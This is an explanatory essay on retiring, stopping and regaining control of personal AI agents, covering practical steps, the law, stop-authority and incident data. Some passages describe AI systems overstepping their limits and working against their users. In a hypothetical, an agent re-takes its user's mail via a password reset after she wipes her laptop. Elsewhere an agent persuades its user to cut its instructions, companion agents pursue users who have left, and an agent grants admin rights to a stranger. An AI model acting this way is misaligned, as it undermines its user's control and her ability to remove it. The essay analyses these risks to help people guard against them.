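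Companies already have procedures for retiring an agent. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity before shutting it down, to find out who uses it and what would fail without it. Sixty days is too short for a household. If the agent renewed Ruth's car insurance in March, a 60-day review in June would miss it, so she should look back a full year.

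| Step | What Ruth loses | How a designer can lower the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the accounts, jobs and settings the agent created | An evening, and anything nobody recorded | Make the harness log each one when the agent creates it |
| 2. Export the agent's records and memory | Whatever other programs can't read | Export plain text, with the date and source of each entry |
| 3. Move the accounts and jobs to Ruth | Jobs that need a model's judgement | Open every account with the user's own email address from the start |
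| 4. Revoke the agent's access, but keep its files for a month | The agent's help | Offer a pause that cancels credentials and keeps settings |
| 5. Uninstall the agent | Its settings, and an easy way back | Show what the uninstaller will delete and what it will leave |
| 6. Have the provider delete its copies | The chance to look up what the agent did | State when the data will leave storage and confirm it afterwards |

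Ruth can ask the agent for the list in step 1, but its memory may be incomplete. She should compare its answer with the welcome messages in her mailbox, the logins in its vault and the regular charges on her bank statement.

The exported memory may mix what Ruth told the agent with what the model concluded about her. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code of 12 open-source agents and components. Among these, an assistant called GAIA accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, while Miru, a companion app, also stores the model's impressions. Ruth should read the file before giving it to a new agent, which might treat the old agent's mistaken impressions as facts.

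She also has to export her data before she switches anything off, because switching a feature off can delete what it has saved. Recall, for example, is a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen so that the user can search them later. According to Microsoft's *policy csp windowsai*, an administrator's policy that stops Recall from saving snapshots also deletes the existing ones. Recall's export function is in preview versions of Windows. It works only in the European Economic Area, and on managed computers only if an administrator allows it.

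For each account the agent opened, Ruth changes the contact address to her own, then replaces the password and the second factor. The Friday job may not need a model. Before she removes the agent, she can ask it to write its sorting rules as an ordinary script, which she tests on a copy of the folder. A script can't replace the morning briefing as easily, because someone has to judge which messages matter.

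Bourgault advises companies to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and to archive its prompts and knowledge so that they can restore it quickly. Keeping the agent deactivated for a month would show Ruth most of what she had missed in step 1. But she should revoke its tokens at the start of the month, since an agent she no longer watches shouldn't have valid credentials. Shanti Greene, who heads data science at AnswerRocket, uses a tool that gives agents access on demand without showing them the credentials, which leaves fewer copies to worry about when an agent is removed.

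Uninstalling can leave more behind than the user expects. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* describes an interactive menu that preselects only the Gateway, the background service. A user who accepts this default stops the agent but leaves its configuration, possibly including credentials, on the disk. To remove the rest, she has to select the other parts herself or use the option that removes everything. She can preview the deletions first.

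The command removes the service before the data, and if it can't remove the service, it keeps the data. This order is sensible because deleting the files first could leave the service running without the program that normally manages it. Deleting the files by hand is riskier because, by default, the folder with the agent's own files is inside its settings folder, so deleting the settings folder removes both. Before removing anything, Ruth should run OpenClaw's backup command. After the removal, she can delete the agent's laptop account and its home folder from her administrator account.

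Ruth leaves the provider's copies until last because deletion is permanent and she may need her account there to request it. Feng and colleagues found that "forgetting" often doesn't erase anything at first. GAIA keeps outdated facts alongside current ones, and Leon, another assistant, marks records as deleted but removes them only after a retention period. She should ask when her data will leave storage, and whether that includes backups and any copies held by a separate company that supplies the model.

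### When the agent controls the laptop and the recovery factors

Suppose instead that Ruth never moved the agent to an account of its own. It now has the only administrator account on the laptop, it can read her login codes in the password manager, and her password resets go to a mailbox that it monitors. If this came about by accident and nothing else seems wrong, she can simply ask the agent to give the rights back. But she can't be sure that it has given back all of them, and if strangers may have influenced it, a request would warn them. In that case, she should work in this order:

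1. She switches off her home router. Turning off Wi-Fi on the laptop isn't enough, because an agent with administrator rights can turn it on again.
2. On her phone, using mobile data, she secures the mailbox that receives her password resets. She gives it a new password and her own recovery details, then ends all other sessions.
3. She replaces the second factors and passwords for her main mail account, her password manager, her bank and the online account linked to her laptop. She ends all other sessions there too, and deletes the agent's jobs on its maker's website.
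4. With the laptop still offline, she signs in through a second administrator account if there is one. Otherwise, she uses the system's recovery mode, a small separate system that starts without the agent's programs.
5. She removes the agent's administrator rights, disables its account and deletes its background service and jobs.
6. If she can't get in, or can't tell what the agent has changed, she erases the disk, reinstalls the operating system and restores only her documents.

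Switching off the router stops programs on the laptop from using its open browser sessions to undo her changes. It doesn't affect the part of the agent that runs on the maker's servers, so she should go straight to the mailbox.

The phone has to be clean, meaning the agent has never been able to control it or read its screen. A borrowed computer might be cleaner, but *how to recover a hacked google account* recommends using a familiar device and location for account recovery, so Ruth's own phone is the best choice as long as the agent has only reached it through the chat app.

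If the agent has changed the mailbox password, Ruth has to use the mail provider's recovery process. Google has a recovery page for cases where someone else has changed the password or recovery phone number. Once she is back in, she should review recent security events and the list of signed-in devices, and correct any recovery number or address she doesn't recognise. Gmail users should also check their filters and forwarding settings, according to Google's *You can still sign in to your account*.

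Ruth needs to change more than one password. Google advises people who think someone else is signed in to their account to change their password on every site where they use the same password as for Google, and on every site that contacts them at their Google email address or uses it as a login. It also advises this for any site whose password they saved in their Google account. That could be nearly all of Ruth's accounts, so she starts with the few in step 3 and works through the rest over the following days.

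Another reason for Ruth to secure her online accounts before the laptop is that she may need them to use recovery mode. Many Windows laptops encrypt their disks and store the recovery key in the owner's Microsoft account, and a Mac may let its owner reset a forgotten password through an Apple account. Before she switches the laptop off, she should find out who has the disk key. If only the agent has it, she should first copy her documents to an external drive while she can still open them, unless the agent is deleting files.

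### How access returns if Ruth starts with the laptop

Most people would probably start with the laptop, because that is where they see the agent. Suppose Ruth does this on a Saturday:

1. At 10:00, she erases the disk and reinstalls the operating system. She is now the only administrator.
2. At 11:30, she changes her mail password. The agent can no longer read her mail, but it can still open the recovery mailbox.
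3. At 7:00 on Sunday, the briefing job starts on the maker's servers and fails. The agent treats this as a fault to repair. It requests a password reset, opens the link in the recovery mailbox and sets a new mail password.
4. At 7:02, it uses her mail to reset the online account linked to the laptop. Whoever controls that account may be able to lock or erase the laptop remotely.
5. At 9:00, Ruth finds that her mail service rejects her password.

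If Ruth had secured the recovery mailbox first, only she could have opened the reset link, and the repair would have failed.

If Ruth restores a full backup from Friday night, she may also bring back the agent's administrator account and its background service. She should copy back only her documents and reinstall her programs from their makers. She should also make the installation drive on another computer, because an agent with administrator rights could have altered one made on the laptop.

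### Phones and computers that an organisation manages

Erasing the disk may not help if an organisation manages the device. ManageEngine sells software that employers use to control phones and computers. According to ManageEngine's *Device Management Revoked by User*, people who enrolled their own device can end the employer's control by selecting "Revoke Management" in an app. This also removes the employer's data from the device. On devices that aren't personal, the organisation can prevent users from revoking its control.

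Which of these applies depends largely on how the device came under management. An organisation can register the iPhones and Macs it buys with Apple. If someone erases a registered device, it checks with Apple during set-up and enrols again. On Android, an employer normally controls the whole phone only if the phone was new or newly reset when it was enrolled. On a phone already in use, the employer gets a separate work area, which the user can delete.

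The choice made on the enrolment screen can determine who has final authority over a device for as long as it lasts. Ruth should enrol her own phone only as a personal device. She should also do this herself, since the agent might follow the instructions in an employer's email and accept full management because that was the first option. The employer would then remain in control even after she removed the agent. When she takes back a laptop, she should check its settings for a management profile or work account that she didn't add.

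If the employer owns the laptop, it may be entitled to keep an agent there that Ruth can't remove. She can still limit what that agent can reach by keeping her private mail and password manager off the machine.

### Removing Microsoft Copilot

An agent that comes with the operating system can be hard to remove even if it has no unusual rights. In January 2026, Microsoft was testing a policy that let administrators uninstall the Copilot app from managed computers. According to ITPro's *Not keen on Microsoft Copilot?*, the policy worked only if the computer also had Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate app; the user had not installed the Copilot app; and nobody had opened the Copilot app in the last 28 days. ITPro advised administrators to make sure that Copilot didn't start automatically at login. Otherwise, each automatic launch could restart the 28-day wait and delay removal.

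The policy has been broadly available since 14 April 2026 under the same conditions, according to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026). Microsoft says it wants a single Copilot app on each device, so the policy isn't a way to remove Copilot altogether. Office Watch's *Windows 11 Can Now Uninstall Copilot* reports a 14-day waiting period, so Microsoft may have shortened it. The first condition may also become outdated, because Microsoft began merging the two apps on Windows in mid-September, according to the schedule in Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess*.

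None of these conditions applies to someone removing the Copilot app from her own computer. Quick Online Tips' *How to Turn Off Copilot in Windows 11, Edge and Office* (2026) explains that she can uninstall it in the Windows settings like any other app. Copilot in other Microsoft products is separate from this app. Users can switch it off one app at a time in the desktop versions of Word and Excel, but not in the web or phone versions. In the Edge browser, hiding the Copilot button doesn't remove Copilot.

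Windows Latest's *Windows 11 now lets you remove Microsoft Copilot app with Group Policy* (2026) reports that the app sometimes comes back after a fresh installation of Windows and, in rare cases, after an update. So if Ruth erases her laptop to get rid of one agent, she may have to uninstall another. In June 2026, Microsoft also resumed automatically installing Microsoft 365 Copilot on computers with its desktop office apps, except in the EEA, though administrators can opt out.

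### Attachment as a cost of leaving

People can also find it hard to leave an agent because they have become attached to it. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine of the women described the agent as a romantic partner. The relationships had lasted between three months and two years.

The women understood the technology and still took their agents' wishes into account. One deleted much of her system prompt, the model's standing instructions, at what she called the agent's "strong suggestion". Another wouldn't let her agent see her through a camera, partly because she wanted to look her best in front of it. She said she might consider a camera pointing elsewhere if the agent strongly requested it. She had also worked hard on an email connection so that the agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters.

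The women nevertheless kept the final decision. One restricted her agent to reading after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another required confirmation before her agent spent any money. A third had her agent delete and revise material after it revealed her occupation in a forum post. But some of these limits came only after something had gone wrong, and Feng and colleagues didn't check how well the women's systems enforced them.

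The interviews contain less evidence about leaving, because Feng and colleagues chose people in lasting relationships with their agents. One participant temporarily stopped using her system when the agent no longer interpreted its memories or expressed itself in familiar ways. She suspected that the underlying model had changed. If she was right, exporting the memory wouldn't have preserved what she valued, because part of it depended on a model she didn't control. Another participant gradually moved from Claude to GPT after repeated faults wore out her patience.

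If an agent can persuade its user to shorten its instructions, it might also persuade her not to remove it. Designers can make this less likely by putting removal in an ordinary settings page, so she doesn't have to discuss it with the agent. They can also decide what the agent does after she stops talking to it. Feng and colleagues found that the instructions for Miru, a companion agent, describe a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and that Miru may send a greeting after a long silence. Another companion, N.E.K.O, has code that pauses contact once the user says goodbye. Ruth wants her agent to summarize her mail, not keep her company, but it could use the same kind of timer to ask why she had left.

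### Exit rights in law

If Ruth lives in the EU, Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her withdraw her consent to the use of her personal data at any time. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a provider that connects a mailbox with one click would struggle to justify a ten-page form for disconnecting it. This right applies only if the provider relies on consent to process her data. If it relies instead on a contract or a legitimate interest, Ruth has to use other rights, such as objection or erasure. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The article also doesn't cover control of a device, so it doesn't entitle her to an administrator password.

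The GDPR also gives people a right to take certain data to another provider, which could help with exporting an agent's memory. This right covers data that Ruth provided, and probably not the model's conclusions about her. She can request a copy of those conclusions under the separate right of access, but the provider doesn't have to supply it in a form that another agent can use.

Article 6(3) of the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platform companies to let users easily uninstall apps from their operating systems, except for apps that are essential to the system or device and that other companies couldn't offer separately. The European Commission's decisions of 2023 and 2024 applied the Act to Windows, Android, iOS and iPadOS, but not to macOS. The article therefore seems to cover the Copilot app on Windows, but it probably doesn't cover Copilot features inside Edge or Word.

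It gives Ruth little help if another company's agent holds the only administrator account, because the duty falls on the maker of the operating system. The maker could reply that it provides an uninstall function, even though Ruth lacks the password to use it. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will be automatically installed on 365 Clients in October* attributes the EEA's exemption from automatic installation to EU rulings, but Microsoft gives no reason in its notice.

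The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to move to another provider or to their own equipment. The notice period can be no longer than two months, and the transition should normally take no more than 30 days. The old provider must let customers export their data and must later erase it. An agent that runs on its maker's servers probably counts as such a service, and a private individual can be a customer. Ruth could then export the data she entered and the data her use of the agent generated, except for the provider's trade secrets. The right doesn't cover software she runs on her own laptop, and it can't guarantee that a new agent will make good use of the old one's memory.

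China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services address a different problem, which is providers making it hard for users to leave. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to go. If a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. Such a rule would cover a commercial companion that pleads with its user to stay, but probably not an agent like Ruth's, which sorts files and summarises mail. It would also be hard to apply to the women Feng and colleagues interviewed, because they had set up their companions themselves on general-purpose models.

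## Who else may stop the agent, and what the law requires

Exit rights let Ruth decide whether to keep her agent. But the agent also affects the people she writes to, the companies whose services it uses, and her employer if she does any work on the laptop. Each of them may have a good reason to stop the agent when Ruth doesn't want to or can't.

### Whose decision should be final

Ruth has the strongest general claim to stop the agent, because it acts on her files and accounts and she bears most of the losses when it goes wrong. She also knows best what she asked for. A provider might mistake the deletion of 200 old messages for a fault when she had ordered it.

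Her claim is weaker when the losses fall on other people. If hidden text in an email makes her agent send false invoices to everyone in her address book, the people who pay them lose more than she does, and she may be asleep and unable to stop it.

Giving the user final authority also assumes that the right person is using the device. A thief with Ruth's unlocked phone can instruct her agent through the chat app. Delays help. For example, if someone tries to change the account password away from a familiar place, Apple's Stolen Device Protection requires them to wait an hour and pass face or fingerprint checks.

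An abusive partner is a harder case, because he may be the administrator and his home is a familiar place. Suppose he set up the laptop and has the agent send him a summary of Ruth's messages every evening. The controls meant to let a user overrule her agent now let him overrule Ruth. She needs someone outside the home who can cut the agent off from her accounts, and a way to ask for this without alerting him. Final authority over a device therefore shouldn't include authority over another person's accounts open on it.

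The agent's provider can notice problems that no single user can. If the same malicious email is misleading thousands of agents, each user sees one odd reply, while the provider may see the pattern and stop all the agents. But a mistaken stop would also affect thousands of people, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. Providers also have commercial interests, and xAI had built the feature behind Grok Bot's unwanted checks. A provider should be able to halt the agent, but that doesn't justify letting it widen the agent's access.

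Ruth's employer is responsible to its customers for the documents she handles at work, so it needs to be able to block her agent's access to them. This doesn't justify control over her private mail. If the agent uses separate credentials for work, the employer can revoke those without affecting the agent's other access.

Online platforms have to protect their other users. Automated use can overload a service, make fraud harder to detect and expose messages that other people wrote. But a platform may also block agents because they skip its advertisements or help users compare prices. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses this conflict with an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's revocable authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has. The agent can't do more in the account than she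 could, and it doesn't become the account's owner.

If the platform may refuse any agent, it can exploit work that others have already done, which economists call hold-up. Suppose Ruth spends time worth $100 teaching her agent to use a travel site, and expects to gain $150 from it. Once she has finished, the site demands $80 to let the agent in. She would pay, because she would still keep $70 of the gain, but she would be $30 worse off overall. If she expects this, she won't start, even though the work was worth doing. Giving users an unconditional right to delegate solves this problem, but agent providers then invest too little in preventing harm to the platform and other people.

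Zhang and Xu therefore propose certifying agents. A platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still exclude one that ignored a revocation, exceeded its limits or failed an audit. Their simulations illustrate how this could reduce the losses from both problems, but don't estimate the effects in any actual dispute. The proposal also depends on who sets the standard and what certification costs, because a volunteer project like OpenClaw might not be able to afford what a large company could.

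The state has the best claim to protect people who have no contract with Ruth or any of these companies, and it can compel a company that refuses to act. But it may stop more than it needs to. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 returned worldwide only on 1 July, as Perez recounts. The government had pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. A person whose agent ran on Fable 5 could have lost it for 19 days without doing anything wrong. Perez would require emergency orders to name the activity they stop, give reasons, expire unless the authority renews them, and allow prompt review.

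### A missed stop and a wrongful one

Perez uses an escalator's emergency button to explain how even the simplest stop can fail. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone there could have pressed the marked button, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

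Pressing an escalator's emergency stop button without cause is also dangerous, because the abrupt stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority was once reluctant to draw attention to its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider died when clothing caught in an escalator. Boston's authority ran a public campaign after the death there. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

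For most of Ruth's tasks, failing to stop a faulty agent does far more harm than stopping a working one. Suppose a faulty agent would destroy ten hours of her work, while stopping a working agent would waste ten minutes. If p is the probability that something is wrong, she loses 600p minutes on average by letting the agent continue and 10(1 - p) minutes by stopping it. Stopping is better when p is above 1/61, or about 1.6%, so a vague suspicion is enough to justify it.

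This changes if someone depends on the agent, for example because it reminds Ruth's father to take his medicine. If a wrongful stop would do as much harm as a missed one, the threshold rises to 50%. An ordinary alarm clock is better for a task like this, because then nobody has to hesitate before stopping the agent.

### Many people may stop, but few may restart or grant

On the same numbers, restarting an agent requires better evidence than stopping it. Ruth risks the ten hours of work if she restarts a faulty agent, but loses only ten minutes if she leaves a working one off a little longer. She should restart it only if the probability that the fault remains is below 1/61.

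Aviation regulators follow this pattern. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again. Perez finds no equivalent sequence in the rules for AI.

Railways gave many people the power to stop a train. Under the 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway, drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others carried detonators, small charges that exploded under a train's wheels to warn its driver. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Similarly, once someone has stopped an agent, neither a lost connection nor a reboot should restart it.

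The power to grant access needs the most protection, because whoever holds it can give themselves the other two. The next table divides the three powers for Ruth's agent.

| Party | What it may stop | What it may restart | What access it may grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Everything the agent does for her | The agent, once no outside block applies | Her own files and accounts |
| Her brother, as a trusted contact | The whole agent | Nothing | None |
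| Anyone in the room | Equipment the agent controls, such as an oven | Nothing | None |
| Provider | The model and jobs on its servers | Nothing, though it can lift its own block | None |
| Employer | Use of work accounts and devices | The agent's work for the employer | Work accounts and files |
| Online platform | Use of its own service | Nothing, though it can lift its own block | None beyond what Ruth has allowed |
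| State | Activity named in a lawful order | Nothing, though it can lift its own order | None |

If one service blocks the agent, its other work can continue. If the provider halts the whole agent and later lifts the block, Ruth decides whether to restart it. Her brother's stop button also leaves her with final authority, because it gives him no access and she can take it away if he misuses it.

The row for anyone in the room comes from a case Perez imagines, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Perez proposes that the law require such equipment to have a marked manual control that anyone can use without a password.

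Giving more people a stop button catches more faults but also causes more needless stops. If five people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fault, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If each also stops a working agent by mistake in 2% of weeks, Ruth will have at least one needless stop in about 10% of weeks. The true miss rate is probably higher than 3%, because people who know others are watching may rely on them.

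### Checking who gave an order

Perez mentions an agent that gave its administrator rights to a stranger it mistook for its owner. Orders to an agent therefore need authentication (a check of who sent them), followed by a check that the sender is allowed to give that particular order.

Perez wants stop commands to be authenticated too, because a stranger could otherwise take over the system as easily as halt it. But a long login delays the stop in an emergency. For a personal agent, a stop from a known device or a physical button should be enough if it only pauses the agent. If the same command also deletes files or transfers control, a forged command could do lasting damage.

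Orders to restart the agent or grant access need a stronger check, such as a hardware key that Ruth has to touch. Each order should also contain a number that works only once, so that nobody can record an order and send it again later. Like the other controls, the program that checks these orders has to run outside the agent. Perez adds that the agent shouldn't be able to decide whether a valid command binds it.

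None of this helps against the abusive partner who knows the password, because his orders pass every check.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. He used 80 to develop his questions, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400. For each incident, they read a summary and up to eight reports and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

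Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available but nobody used it, as on the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. When the system was stopped, it was usually by a company, a regulator, a court or an infrastructure provider. Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs inside the system.

What was missing depended on how independently the system acted:

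| Type of system | Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 538 | 467 (87%) | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 59 | 34 (58%) | 25 |
| Agentic | 35 | 5 (14%) | 30 |

For ordinary AI systems, someone could usually have stopped the harm but lacked the authority to do so or to make others do it. For agentic systems, the technical means were usually missing. This seems to support concentrating on working stop controls for personal agents, but the evidence is thin because just six of the 30 agentic cases without technical means involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

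The 80% also doesn't measure how often people fail to stop AI in general, because a fault that someone quietly stops before it does harm is less likely to reach an incident database. If a company withdrew a system after the harm was complete, Perez didn't count that as a stop.

Language models made it possible to classify every incident twice, but two models can agree and both be wrong. They agreed in 80% of cases on what stopped the system and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when most cases have the same answer, as they did here.

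Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance, but decided the disputed cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. The distinction between missing authority and missing technology has no agreement figure and depends heavily on a rule that classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The finding that most incidents had no stop is therefore more reliable than the explanation of what was missing.

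### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law address a system already in operation. The Korean law lets the head of a central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown when there is imminent danger to life or body. In Korea, Ruth could receive such a request and would have to comply unless she had good cause not to.

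Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and the system then halts in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, or specify what evidence justifies pressing the button or who may allow a restart. A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override.

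Ruth's agent almost certainly falls outside this article. The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Summarising mail and sorting documents aren't on the list. The Act also exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes.

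That would change if Ruth ran a business and used the agent to rank job applicants, because she would be using it professionally and for a listed purpose. If the maker hadn't intended it for hiring, she could become its provider under the law and have to supply the stop button herself. The maker would have to help her with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such use.

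The duty isn't in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Separately, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, so an order could still apply to the model behind Ruth's agent.

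In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

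The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives as examples a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for a restart.

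The House bill went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. It wouldn't impose any duty on Ruth or give her a stop button of her own, though an order could shut down the model her agent uses. IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems, but doesn't specify who would have to comply. Neither bill had become law by early October.

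Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework, leaving AI subject to state laws and general statutes. Courts may now have to decide what those laws require. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

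### Revoking authority in agency law

Agency law already addresses what happens when a person dismisses a representative who then keeps making deals for them. It calls the person the principal and the representative the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of its user, not as an agent in this sense. Courts may still draw on the same rules, because a program that orders goods for its user raises similar questions.

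A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, though she may then owe compensation. The main exception is a power given as security, for example to a lender. Revocation takes effect between principal and agent once the agent has notice of it.

Outsiders don't know what the principal has told the agent, so they may rely on its apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads them to reasonably believe that it is acting for her. Apparent authority can continue after the actual authority has ended, until the outsider no longer has good reason to believe in it, usually because someone has told them. The principal created the impression and can correct it with a message. Without this rule, outsiders would have to check with her before every deal.

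Suppose Ruth tells her plumber that her agent will arrange some repairs, and the agent books two visits by email from its own address. She dismisses the agent on Monday but overlooks a job on the maker's servers, which books a third visit on Tuesday. The plumber has no reason to doubt the message. If a court applied the rules of agency, Ruth would probably have to pay for the third visit.

When Ruth revokes a token at an online shop, the shop's system records it, but the plumber never issued a token, so her security settings would not notify him. When she dismisses her agent, she should also write to the people it dealt with on her behalf. She is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the software. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

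Under German law, a written power of attorney creates a problem similar to the one with tokens. If a principal gives her agent the document and the agent shows it to others, the power continues until the principal gets the document back or has it declared void. Someone who knew or should have known that the authority had ended can't rely on the document.

Blycha and colleagues want to make an agent's authority visible to outsiders. Current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap. Their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, would register each agent under one or more identified people or organisations. The agent would carry legal terms that software can evaluate, and the system would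 check them when the agent acts. Revocation, which they call a "legal kill switch", would end the agent's authority.

If a shop had to check such a register before accepting an order, it could no longer reasonably rely on an agent whose authority had ended. But whoever ran the register could stop every agent in it, and a list of private individuals' agents could reveal a lot about those people. The proposal is aimed mainly at organisations, and its effects still need testing. Blycha and colleagues also list participants outside the system as one of its limits. The plumber would probably be one of these participants, so Ruth would still have to tell him herself.
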